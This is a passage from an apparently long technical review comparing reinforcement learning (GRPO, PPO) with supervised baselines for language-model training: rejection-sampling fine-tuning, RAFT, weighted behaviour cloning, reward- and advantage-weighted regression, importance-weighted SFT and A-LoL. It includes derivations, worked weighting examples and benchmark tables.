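GRPO also made the models write longer answers, which complicates the comparison because any response that reached 4,352 tokens was cut off and scored zero. On the test problems, between 1.3% and 10.3% of each GRPO model's responses were cut off, compared with at most 3.3% for RFT. Every seed trained with GRPO on the mixed or curated prompts exceeded the 5% limit that Chaudhry had set for a headline result. However, GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points on the test if every cut-off RFT response were counted as correct and every cut-off GRPO response as wrong.

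On the OOD problems, between 20% and 55% of GRPO responses hit the limit, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion from those scores. When an exploratory rerun doubled the limit, GRPO's lead on the curated set rose to 15.0 points on the test problems and 11.5 on the OOD ones, so the original limit had probably reduced GRPO's measured advantage.

With many attempts, the advantage disappeared. On 100 of the test problems, the starting model's pass@64 was 98.0%, while the GRPO arms reached 95.7% to 96.7% and the one-round RFT arms 94.0% to 96.3%. GRPO raised accuracy on a single sampled attempt from 42.5% to between 70.1% and 77.1%, but it did not expand the set of problems the model could solve. This test could hardly have shown an expansion, however, because the starting model failed on only two of the 100 problems.

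### Two studies in which selection came close to GRPO

Xiong and colleagues judged selection much more favourably. They trained two models on mathematics problems from a pool of about 860,000, sampling four responses to each of 1,024 prompts in every iteration. For RAFT, they kept only the highest-scoring responses, normally the correct ones. They also tested RAFT++, which adds importance weights and PPO's clipping because the model makes several updates before it samples again. The scores below are average accuracies on three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 sampled responses per problem.

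| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

GRPO raised the Qwen model's score by 32.7 points, RAFT by 28.7 and RAFT++ by 32.5. For the Llama model, the gains were 15.3 points with GRPO, 12.8 with RAFT and 14.5 with RAFT++. GRPO's lead on the Qwen model is therefore 4.0 points over RAFT and 0.2 over RAFT++. Both baselines use the reward only to select examples, so much of GRPO's apparent lead over plain RAFT came from its handling of slightly outdated samples. Clipping was essential to this, since importance weights without clipping did worse than plain RAFT.

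RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues link the slowdown to a rapid fall in entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible outputs. Entropy fell quickly when the model trained only on correct responses, and the model became less likely to try different solutions. When they raised the upper clipping limit in the Llama run, entropy fell less and the later scores improved. A short experiment could therefore make selection look better compared with GRPO than a long one would.

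They also tested GRPO's components separately to find out why it beat REINFORCE. In their version of REINFORCE, a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so when all four responses to a prompt are wrong, training makes them less probable but has no correct response to reinforce. GRPO ignores such prompts. Removing them from REINFORCE brought the largest improvement in training reward, and dividing by the standard deviation then added little. RFT also skips these prompts, since they have no correct responses to keep. This may be why RAFT beat REINFORCE on the Llama model, and why further filtering helped RFT so little in Chaudhry's experiment.

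Samineni and colleagues argue on more theoretical grounds that GRPO with a correct-or-wrong reward is a form of filtered supervised training. RL theory deals with sequences of decisions whose consequences unfold over time. When a language model writes a response, the "state" is the text so far, each new token is added to it, and the reward arrives only at the end. GRPO also gives every token in the response the same advantage. In their view, these features reduce the problem to a single decision, choosing a whole response to a prompt.

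The derivation starts from the GRPO objective and leaves out the KL penalty. It then assumes that the importance weights stay inside the clipping range. With only two possible rewards, all correct responses to a prompt share one advantage, A⁺, and all wrong ones share another, A⁻. Near the start of each round of updates, where the importance weights are close to 1, and apart from a scaling by response length, the update for that prompt is proportional to

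A⁺ Σ ∇ log π(correct response) + A⁻ Σ ∇ log π(wrong response)

The first sum is the RFT update on fresh samples, and the second has a negative weight. Samineni and colleagues replaced the two advantages with equal fixed weights. They compared GRPO with three versions of this method, which trained on only correct responses, only wrong ones, or both. Each version drew five new responses per prompt in every iteration. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

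| Model and test | GRPO | Correct responses only | Correct and wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.9% | 51.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2% | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 57.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 84.6% | 82.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7% | 44.0% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4% | 53.6% | 65.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown | 56.0% | 56.9% | 54.9% |

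The version that trains on both correct and incorrect responses came within about two points of GRPO in every row except one. On GSM8K, it also scored 83.7% against GRPO's 82.4% with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model, and 91.5% against 92.1% with Qwen3-8B. So GRPO's exact weights seem to matter little in most of these tests. But this version isn't RFT, because it also trains on incorrect responses. The version that trains only on correct responses trailed GRPO by 2.6 to 4.7 points on GSM8K. On Countdown, it ranged from 6.3 points ahead to 17.9 behind. GRPO's KL penalty partly explains this version's lead with the smallest model. The correct-only version had no KL penalty, and GRPO scored 42.4% without one.

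The equivalence is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The supervised form still has the negative weights and fresh samples that separate an RL algorithm from one-round RFT, so the derivation doesn't imply that the two will perform alike.

The scores are also imperfect evidence. The DeepSeekMath model had already been instruction-tuned on mathematics, yet it scored close to zero on GSM8K before the experiment began. That score is unlikely to reflect its mathematical ability, and the scoring program probably rejected its answer format. If so, any method that taught the model the right format would show a large gain.

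### Why the results disagree

Chaudhry found a gap of 8 to 11 points between GRPO and RFT, while the gaps in the other two studies were mostly much smaller. The table compares the arms trained only on correct or top-scoring responses.

| | Chaudhry, one round | Chaudhry, iterated | Xiong and colleagues | Samineni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New samples | Once | In three rounds | Every iteration | Every iteration |
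| Training problems | 73 to 100 | 73 | About 860,000 | About 7,500 to 8,000 |
| Responses per prompt in each draw | 192 | 64 | 4 | 5 |
| GRPO's lead in points | 8.4 to 10.9 | 7.7 | 0.2 to 4.0 | 2.6 to 4.7 on GSM8K |

The most likely explanation is how often the model draws new samples. One-round RFT on the mixed prompts made four passes over the same 7,961 responses, all written by the starting model. In the other studies, the model trained on its own recent responses, so any progress on hard problems soon produced more correct solutions to learn from. The gain from iterated RFT supports this explanation, as does the earlier *DeepSeekMath* result that RFT on fresh samples beat RFT on samples from the starting model.

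The number of problems differed almost as much. At 1,024 prompts per iteration, Xiong and colleagues could train for about 840 iterations before repeating a problem. Repeating a few dozen prompts may favour GRPO, which adjusts its weights as each prompt's success rate changes. The choice of model could also matter. Even random rewards greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B in other work, so a near-tie on that model is weak evidence about how the algorithms compare. This explanation is less convincing on its own because RAFT++ also came close to GRPO on Llama.

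Differences in how accuracy was measured can't explain the disagreement. Chaudhry's main results use the model's most probable answer, whereas Xiong and colleagues average over sampled answers. But Chaudhry's gap between GRPO and RFT is wider with sampled answers. On the mixed prompts, GRPO reached 77.1% and RFT 54.4%.

Running RFT on Chaudhry's 100 prompts with new samples at every step would settle whether old samples caused most of the gap. If RFT then came within a few points of GRPO, they did. Chaudhry did not run this experiment, so he claims only that GRPO beat this particular RFT recipe at this budget. Fresh samples may not close the gap, since selection trailed GRPO by almost 18 points on Countdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B despite using fresh samples in every iteration.

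Comparing RL with one-round RFT tests whether a single pass of sampling and filtering is enough. One-round RFT takes less compute and is often what a developer would use instead of RL. Testing whether the RL algorithm itself adds anything requires an RFT arm that samples as often as the RL arm.

### When checking is easier than generating

All of these comparisons use a verifier that has access to the right answers. When the reward comes from a model trained on human preferences, it isn't obvious why fitting that model first should help, since the preference data could train the policy directly, as in DPO. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that fitting a reward model first doesn't help under ideal conditions, and then investigate why it does in practice.

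Their proof uses the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two rewards into the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The direct route replaces the reward r with log π(y|x) and searches for the policy that makes the recorded preferences most probable. The two-stage route first finds the best-fitting reward, then uses RL to find the policy with the highest expected reward plus entropy. That policy is proportional to exp(r).

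Suppose the available reward models are exactly the functions log π(y|x), where π is an available policy. The best-fitting reward is then log π̂, where π̂ is the policy that the direct route would have found. The second stage computes exp(log π̂) = π̂, so RL produces the same policy as the direct route. A second theorem extends the result to DPO and a KL penalty, provided the available policies include the ideal solutions. Sampling can't add information about human preferences either, because the labels on the new samples come from a reward model trained on the old data.

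In practice the two routes gave different results. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and asked GPT-4o whether it preferred each summary to one written by a person. All policies and reward models of a given size started from the same SFT model and used the same human preferences. In the "online" arms, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and the policy trained on that pair with the DPO loss. The figures are win rates over three seeds.

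| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the human preferences | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| The same, for two epochs | 52.2% | Not tested |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The online arm led by 6.4 points for the smaller model and 5.9 for the larger, with the same loss and the same number of steps from SFT. Extra training doesn't explain the smaller model's further gain in the last row, because a second epoch on the original preferences reached only 52.2%.

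Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations before arriving at their own.

| Possible explanation | Evidence they give |
|---|---|
| New samples contain new information | The reward model's labels contain nothing beyond the original preferences and the shared starting model |
| Offline training controls drift from the reference model less well | The gap appears even though both arms use the same form of regularisation |
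| Extra samples make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the prompts raised the win rates by only 0.5 and 0.4 points |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | With preferences collected only on the SFT model's summaries, online DPO still raised the DPO model from 56.8% to 65.2% |
| Reward models generalise better to new responses | They do, but this leaves open why they should |

The evidence against the fourth explanation is mixed. Online DPO from the SFT model beat ordinary DPO by only 2.0 points on the narrower data, compared with 6.4 before. Swamy and colleagues expected this, because this condition essentially replaced GPT-4o's labels on one model's summaries with the reward model's labels. There was also no control with a second epoch of ordinary DPO, so part of the rise to 65.2% may come from extra training.

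Their explanation is that checking a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can often learn a simple function from fewer examples than a complicated one, even when it is large enough to represent both. The two-stage route uses the limited preference data to learn the simple checker. RL then searches only among policies that are best according to some simple checker, a much smaller set than the one DPO chooses from.

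If checking a summary is simpler than writing one, a small reward model should choose summaries nearly as well as a large one. In one test of this, which used best-of-n sampling with up to 25 summaries per post, a reward model much smaller than the policy gave almost the same win rates as one of equal size, and a much larger one brought no clear benefit.

If this explanation is right, the advantage should also vanish when checking is no easier than writing. In one experiment, the summaries were two words long, so writing them was about as easy as judging them. Online DPO raised the win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%, a far smaller gain than before. In another, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a particular human summary that the model could not see. Checking would require access to that summary, and a model with access could simply copy it. Online DPO scored 0.352, slightly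 below ordinary DPO's 0.354, while a second epoch of ordinary DPO reached 0.358.

Both results fit the prediction, though each experiment changed more than the difficulty of checking. The two-word task used GPT-4o's preferences instead of people's, and the ROUGE-L task replaced human judgement with a score that captures little of what makes a summary good. The evidence also comes from small models and a single type of task, so Swamy and colleagues say only that they failed to disprove their explanation.

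The online arms in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* are closer to selection than the word "online" suggests. The model sampled each set of 25 summaries once, before training, and the reward model only picked the best and the worst. This single round of sampling was enough to beat direct training on the preference dataset, which had almost 93,000 training examples, whereas a single round on 100 prompts barely improved the main accuracy measure in Chaudhry's experiment. The online arms also learned from the worst summary in each set, so an RFT arm trained only on the best would show how much of the gain selection could achieve by itself. Such an arm is a natural baseline for any claim that online RL beats DPO.

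## Third baseline: weighting examples by their reward

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) uses each score only to decide whether to keep a response. With a threshold of 0.55, responses that score 0.6 and 0.9 get the same weight, and a response that scores 0.5 gets none. Weighted behaviour cloning (wBC) keeps every response and weights it by its score. It still trains on a fixed dataset with a supervised loss, so it tests whether the extra detail in the scores helps before any reinforcement learning (RL) begins.

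### What weighted behaviour cloning fits

For N examples with rewards rᵢ, wBC minimises

−(1/N) Σ rᵢ log π(yᵢ|xᵢ)

Let μ(y|x) be the data policy, the distribution that the example responses came from. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* points out that this kind of loss fits the policy to a distribution proportional to μ × r, if no reward is negative. If two responses to the same prompt are equally common in the data and one has twice the reward, the ideal wBC model makes the higher-reward response twice as probable as the other.

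Weighting examples by their reward only weakly favors the better ones. For a single prompt, a model that fits the weighted distribution exactly has an expected reward equal to the mean reward in the data plus the variance divided by the mean. If rewards average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected reward rises only to 0.8125.

If a response has a negative reward, the loss can fall without limit as the response's probability approaches zero. Researchers can shift the rewards until they are all positive, but the size of the shift changes the examples' relative weights, as the example below shows.

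A researcher whose only reward is a correct-or-wrong verifier can skip this baseline, since wBC is then identical to RFT.

### From a limit on drift to a weighted loss

Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal introduced reward-weighted regression (RWR) for robot control in 2007. RWR replaces the reward in the wBC loss with exp(r/β), where β is a positive constant called the temperature. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) replaces the reward in the exponent with the advantage A, which gives a weight of exp(A/β). Both weights come from improving a policy as much as possible while keeping it close to the data.

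For one prompt, the aim is to maximise

Σ π(y|x) A(x,y) − β KL(π ‖ μ)

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Peng and colleagues start with a fixed limit on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and β is then the price of exceeding it. The derivation has four steps:

1. Differentiate with respect to each probability π(y|x), with a constant λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1. At the maximum, A − β log(π/μ) − β − λ = 0.
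2. Solve for π. The best policy is π*(y|x) = μ(y|x) exp(A(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.
3. A network usually can't represent π* exactly, so choose the network with the smallest KL(π* ‖ π). This is the same as maximising Σ π*(y|x) log π(y|x).
4. Substitute the formula for π*. The quantity to maximise becomes the average, over responses drawn from μ, of exp(A/β)/Z(x) × log π(y|x).

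The last line is ordinary negative log-likelihood (NLL) training with a weight on each example. The dataset consists of responses drawn from μ, so the researcher never has to calculate μ, which helps when people or an unknown model wrote the responses. The weights are always positive, so every response keeps some influence. A-LoL, the method of Baheti and colleagues, instead multiplies by the advantage and discards responses whose advantage is negative.

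In control problems, the derivation also needs an approximation, because a new policy visits different situations from those in the data. Training on single complete responses avoids this approximation, because the policy doesn't affect which prompts it receives.

### Four responses to one prompt

Suppose a dataset has four responses to one prompt, with rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The wBC weights, divided by their total of 2.2, are 0.41, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.09.

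For advantage weights, we subtract the mean reward of 0.55 from each reward to get advantages of 0.35, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.35. Dividing each advantage by β = 0.2 and exponentiating gives 5.75, 1.28, 0.78 and 0.17. We then divide these by their total to get weights of 0.72, 0.16, 0.10 and 0.02.

The effective sample size shows how concentrated the weights are. It is the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision:

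effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

It is 3.3 for wBC and 1.8 for the advantage weights. The last column of the table gives the expected reward of a model that fits the weighted examples exactly, always measured with the original rewards.

| Weights | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Effective sample size | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain NLL | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.55 |
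| wBC | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| wBC after adding 1 to every reward | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 3.9 | 0.59 |
| Advantage weights, β = 1 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 3.8 | 0.61 |
| Advantage weights, β = 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 0.80 |
| The same after adding 1 to every reward | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 0.80 |
| Advantage weights, β = 0.05 | 0.997 | 0.002 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

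Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change which responses are better or by how much, but it moves wBC most of the way back to plain NLL. The advantages stay the same because the mean reward also rises by 1.

This matters most when the reward comes from a model trained on human preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model described earlier, only the difference between two rewards affects the predicted preference, so the data can't determine where zero lies. Two reward models that predict the same preference for every comparison can therefore give different wBC results. Researchers who use wBC with such a reward need to state how they rescaled it, and it makes sense to choose the rescaling before training.

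Multiplying the rewards has the opposite effect. Doubling every reward leaves the normalised wBC weights unchanged, but it changes the advantage weights in the same way as halving β to 0.1, which gives the best response 94% of the weight.

### Choosing β and comparing prompts

The temperature β connects this baseline to the two before it. As β grows, the weights approach those of plain NLL training. As β approaches zero, only the highest-reward response to each prompt counts, which is the same as selection with the reward. A sweep over β therefore shows whether an intermediate value beats both extremes. The best value needs to be chosen on validation data, and the other arms need a similar amount of tuning.

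With a correct-or-wrong reward, a correct response gets exp(1/β) times the weight of a wrong one to the same prompt. At β = 0.2 that is a factor of 148, so the wrong responses hardly count and the method is close to RFT.

For a single prompt, RWR and advantage-weighted regression (AWR) give the same weights after normalisation, because subtracting the mean reward divides every exponential by the same number. They differ in how they weight responses to different prompts. If the average reward is 0.9 for responses to an easy prompt and 0.2 for responses to a hard one, then with β = 0.2, RWR gives a typical response to the easy prompt 33 times as much weight as a typical response to the hard one, while AWR gives them equal weight.

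Experiments by Peng and colleagues suggest that this correction is important. On six simulated control tasks, with five seeds each, AWR always finished with a higher return than RWR. The return was 5,067 against 181 for a four-legged walker, and 229 against 185 for a landing task. AWR also reuses older data, so not all of the gap comes from the advantage. But when Peng and colleagues removed only the subtracted value, performance fell noticeably.

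A language dataset may have only one or two responses per prompt, too few to estimate an average reward. The researcher then needs a separate estimate of the expected reward, and any errors in it carry over into the example weights. In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better estimate helps robots that search for objects. They gave the networks that estimate the advantage extra sensor data that the policy never received. This version beat an otherwise identical version of AWR whose estimates used only the policy's observations. The same approach is possible with text, since a scorer can be given an answer key that the model won't have when it is used.

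Subtracting the average doesn't quite give every prompt the same total weight. The exact derivation divides each weight by Z(x), which differs from prompt to prompt, but Peng and colleagues leave it out of the final objective. Without it, prompts with more varied rewards get more total weight. In the example with β = 0.2, the four exponentials average about 2.0, whereas they would average exactly 1 if all four rewards were identical. When each prompt has several responses, dividing each weight by the total for that prompt removes the difference.

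### Clipping, sampling and the hidden learning rate

Exponential weights can become very large, so Peng and colleagues, who used β = 0.05, capped every weight at 20. For the four responses above, β = 0.05 gives the best one a raw weight of about 1,097, which the cap cuts to 20. This lowers its share of the total weight from 99.7% to 87% and raises the effective sample size from 1.0 to 1.3. The cap takes effect at an advantage of 0.15, so a response that beats the average by 0.2 gets the same weight as one that beats it by 0.4. Peng and colleagues chose these settings for control tasks, and the same values are unlikely to suit a reward between 0 and 1.

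The weights can also determine how often each example is sampled, instead of multiplying its loss. Larchenko (2026), in *Learning to Fold*, did this for a clothes-folding robot, with advantages clipped to between −2 and 2, so the most favoured frames were about 55 times as likely to be sampled as the least favoured ones. The two methods give the same gradient in expectation. But an example with a loss weight of 0.02 still requires a full pass through the network, while a sampler would rarely load it at all. Larchenko considers sampling more data-efficient, though his report on a competition entry has no controlled test of this.

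Under weighted sampling, an epoch no longer means one pass through the data. With the β = 0.2 weights, for example, the best of the four responses makes up 72% of the draws for its prompt. It is therefore better to match the arms on optimiser steps and training tokens. Weighted sampling also distorts the data for other networks trained on the same batches. Larchenko had to reweight the losses for his model's auxiliary predictions, including the probability of success, to correct for this.

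The average size of the weights causes a less visible error. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) gives a simple case with a reward of 0 or 1. If N₊ of N sampled responses are valid, the policy gradient is N₊/N times the supervised gradient on the valid ones. When a quarter of the responses are valid, the same learning rate therefore produces a step one quarter as large.

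The same thing happens with wBC. The four rewards average 0.55, so under plain gradient descent the updates are roughly half as large as with plain NLL. Adding 1 to every reward raises the average weight to 1.55 and makes the updates nearly three times as large. For RWR with β = 0.2, adding 1 multiplies every weight by 148. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. This cancels most of the effect of a constant factor, but not the effect of changes in the average weight between batches.

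An apparent gain from weighting could therefore come from a better learning rate. Dividing every weight by the average over the training set removes the constant factor. Each arm still needs its own learning-rate search, because concentrating weight on a few examples also makes the gradients noisier.

Weighting by reward concentrates training on some of the examples. At an effective sample size of 1.8 out of 4, the weighted arm learns from the equivalent of less than half the data that plain NLL uses. If it performs worse, the reward may have been informative, but not enough to make up for the lost data. Shuffling the rewards among the responses is a useful control because it keeps the same set of weights but removes their information about the responses.

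### Weighting, filtering and labelling during pretraining

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) made an early comparison of these objectives for language models. It compared them in pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, using models with 124 million parameters trained from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. The three tasks were to avoid generating offensive text, personal information, and Python code that breaks the PEP8 style guide. An automatic scorer gave a reward to each sentence or line of code.

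They compared ordinary likelihood training with five objectives that use the reward:

| Objective | How it uses the reward |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Drops documents whose average reward is below a threshold |
| Conditional training | Puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line, then asks for "good" text when the model is used |
| Unlikelihood training | Lowers the probability of tokens in low-reward passages |
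| RWR | Weights each sentence or line by exp(r/β) |
| AWR | Does the same with a learned estimate of the advantage |

Conditional training gave the best trade-off between avoiding bad text and keeping general ability. Its samples had an average offensiveness score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training. Filtering ranked first or second at avoiding bad text on every task, but on two of the three tasks it also moved the model furthest from a much more capable model, which was the study's main measure of lost ability.

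RWR and AWR did poorly, reducing the bad text only slightly and losing a significant amount of general ability. The exception was a test of writing working code, where both matched or beat conditional training. Korbak and colleagues tuned β, the learning rate and the batch size for each task, so poorly chosen settings are not an obvious explanation for the weak results.

The distribution of the rewards may explain this. Most sentences in ordinary text are not offensive, so their rewards are nearly equal, and so are their exponential weights. But a filter set at a percentile drops a fixed share of documents no matter how close the scores are. If this explanation is right, weighting should do better on data with widely spread rewards, such as a model's own attempts at a hard task.

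These results provide little direct evidence about fine-tuning with a reward for correctness, because the models were tiny by current standards and the rewards concerned harm and style. Korbak and colleagues did compare fine-tuned models, which switched to one of the five objectives after ordinary pretraining on half or 90% of the tokens. On personal information, the best of these scored 0.0018 and 0.0023 respectively, against 0.0013 for conditional training from the start (lower is better). The researchers also tried RL with a KL penalty but left it out because it was not competitive with the supervised methods, so the study is not a fair test of supervised weighting against RL.

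Later work used conditional training more than weighting. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google's PaLM 2 team got good results on offensive text by adding markers to only a fraction of the pretraining data. Larchenko combined both ideas in 2026 by sampling good examples more often and giving the robot's policy the advantage as an input.

Labels don't always work, however. In *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, Zhou and Levine (2026) trained control policies on the numerical advantage of each action and then requested actions with a high advantage. The request often had little effect. Across 20 tasks, changing the requested advantage from low to high altered the actions less than half as much as changing the random noise did. The gradients were also almost the same with true and random labels. Korbak and colleagues used only two markers, which may be easier to learn than a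 continuous scale. A researcher who includes a conditional arm can easily check for this failure by requesting good and bad responses and comparing their rewards.

### Supervised training as a bound on expected reward

Supervised training on selected examples often does well even though it never maximises the reward directly. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) explains this by showing that such training maximises a lower bound on the expected reward.

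The expected reward of a policy π can be written as an average over responses from the data policy μ:

expected reward = average over μ of r × π(y|x)/μ(y|x)

For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality only at u = 1. Putting π/μ in place of u gives

expected reward ≥ average over μ of r log π(y|x) + a constant

for rewards that are never negative. The constant doesn't depend on π. With rewards of 0 and 1, the first term is the log-likelihood of the accepted examples multiplied by the acceptance rate, which is the RFT objective. With graded rewards, it is the wBC objective. Improving either one therefore raises a floor under the expected reward.

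The gap between the lower bound and the true expected reward grows as the policy moves away from the data. Suppose that half of the data policy's responses are acceptable, and that the trained policy gives an acceptable response with probability p but keeps the relative probabilities within the acceptable and unacceptable groups unchanged. The expected reward is p, and the lower bound is 0.5 × (1 + log(p/0.5)). The two are equal at p = 0.5, but the bound is only 0.79 at p = 0.9 and 0.85 at p = 1.

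Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound with importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning (iw-SFT), which multiplies the loss on each accepted example by π_old/μ, where π_old is a recent copy of the policy. Applying the same inequality to π/π_old gives a bound that equals the true expected reward when π = π_old, and its gradient there is the exact policy gradient. In the example, the bound at p = 0.9 becomes 0.9 once π_old equals π.

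The weight is larger for examples that have become more probable during training. It multiplies by π, which cancels the factor of 1/π that Jiang and colleagues found in plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and that *GFT* (2026) also derives.

A tighter bound doesn't guarantee a better model. When rewards are 0 or 1, a policy that fits the accepted examples perfectly already has an expected reward of 1, even though the plain bound is loose there. Any benefit from a tighter bound must come from how a limited network learns and generalises before it fits those examples perfectly. Graded rewards leave more room for improvement, because the ideal wBC policy in the four-response example has an expected reward of only 0.66, while the best response scores 0.9.

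The extra weights add no information about quality, because they come from the model's own probabilities and every accepted example still has the same reward. If iw-SFT beats SFT on the same curated data, the gain comes from the training objective, not from a more informative reward. Qin and Springenberg also extend the method to data with quality scores, and only that version uses more of the reward than selection does.

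Implementations have to approximate the weights. μ is unknown when people or several models wrote the data, so implementations use a reference model's probabilities instead. The ratio also grows quickly with length. If each of 500 tokens becomes 1% more probable, the ratio for the whole response is about 145. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tests a version with a separate ratio for each token, clipped to between 0.2 and 1.8 as in the original work. Clipping keeps training stable, but the gradient is no longer the exact policy gradient.

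Qin and Springenberg report that iw-SFT scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. Tests by other researchers have been less favourable. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) found that iw-SFT scored below plain SFT on one mathematics test with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and on another with an 8-billion-parameter one. However, after iw-SFT those models averaged only 2.3% and 6.9% across five tests, which is too close to zero to rank methods reliably. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* also reports better final performance for its own method than for iw-SFT. Both teams were proposing rival methods and had little reason to tune iw-SFT as carefully as their own.

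## Advantage-weighted offline methods

Advantage-Leftover Lunch (A-LoL) applies advantage weighting to language models. Baheti and colleagues compared it with several simpler methods, including weighted behaviour cloning (wBC), so their results give a rough idea of what each component adds.

### How A-LoL works

A-LoL treats the whole response as one action with one reward, so any program or model that scores complete responses can supply the reward, and a researcher can add several scores together. Some RL methods instead treat every token as a separate action, which means working out how much each token contributed to the final reward.

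Training starts from a reference model that has already had negative log-likelihood (NLL) training on the dataset. The method then has five steps:

1. Sample one response from the reference model to each validation prompt and score it.
2. Keep the reference model fixed and train a small network on top of it to predict these scores from the prompts. Its prediction, V(x), estimates the reward that the reference model earns on average for prompt x.
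3. Compute the advantage of every training response, A = R(x,y) − V(x).
4. Discard the examples with negative advantages.
5. Train a copy of the reference model on the remaining examples, sampling each one in proportion to its advantage.

Each update follows the ordinary NLL gradient with two extra factors:

−A(x,y) × clip(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × ∇ log π(y|x)

The middle factor is the importance weight, which equals 1 at the start of training. Baheti and colleagues set ε to 0.9, which keeps the weight between 0.1 and 1.9. Without clipping, the loss soon stopped being a valid number. PPO's clipping can stop an update, but the clipping in A-LoL's published pseudocode only caps the weight, so training keeps raising a response's probability even after its weight reaches the cap.

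The probability of a whole response changes so much during training that clipping affects most examples. In the main experiment, 66% of the importance weights were above 1.9 and 23% were below 0.1, so clipping set the weight to either 1.9 or 0.1 for almost nine examples in ten.

The advantage also counts twice, once in the sampling and once in the loss, so an example's average influence is proportional to A². The four responses from the previous section have advantages of 0.35, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.35, and A-LoL discards the last two. Sampling alone would give the best response 7 times the weight of the second, but sampling and loss weighting together give it 49 times the weight, or 98% of the total.

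The value estimate takes little compute but is rough. In the main experiment, the small network learned from only 280 responses in about ten minutes. The estimate also describes the reference model, not the one being trained. As the new model improves, examples that beat the reference model's expected reward may be worse than what the new model writes, but A-LoL keeps training on them. Baheti and colleagues accepted this because updating the estimate throughout training would take much more compute.

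### Special cases and variants

R-LoL replaces the advantage with the raw reward and includes NLL training and wBC as special cases. The methods in the table differ mainly in two ways.

| Method | Score in the weight | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | 1 | 1 |
| NLL on filtered data | 1 or 0 | 1 |
| wBC | Reward | 1 |
| R-LoL | Reward | Clipped ratio for the whole response |
| Reward GOLD | Reward | Current probability of each token, with a minimum |
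| A-LoL (ref. free) | Advantage | 1 |
| A-LoL | Advantage | Clipped ratio for the whole response |
| A-LoL seq. | Advantage | Clipped ratio for each token |
| A-LoL KL | Advantage | 1, with a penalty for drift |

Reward GOLD adapts GOLD, an algorithm that Pang and He published in 2021. GOLD replaces the reference model's probability in the importance weight with a constant and rewards each token separately. Baheti and colleagues kept the constant but used one reward for the whole response. Because the denominator is constant, a token with a current probability of 0.9 gets nine times the weight of one with a probability of 0.1, so training concentrates on text to which the model already assigns high probability.

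Despite its name, A-LoL seq. uses a separate importance weight for each token. Only 24% of these weights fell outside the clipping range, compared with 89% of whole-response weights, so they give more detail about how the model has changed.

A-LoL KL adds a penalty of strength β for moving away from the reference model. Because the reference model is fixed, the penalty's gradient on a training example is β∇log π(y|x), so the example's weight under the published formula is A − β. Any example with an advantage below β gets a negative weight, and training makes it less probable. This may explain why the variant was unstable. Its validation reward fell towards the end of the main experiment, and its output degenerated on another task.

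### Dividing up a 12.6-point gain

The main experiment used the assistant conversations described earlier, from the Helpful and Harmless Assistant dataset. The reference model was LLaMA-7B with a publicly available adapter (a small set of extra weights) already trained on this dataset. Baheti and colleagues ran each method with three seeds. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters scored the training responses, and a larger one with about 6.5 billion scored the final models on 8,207 test conversations.

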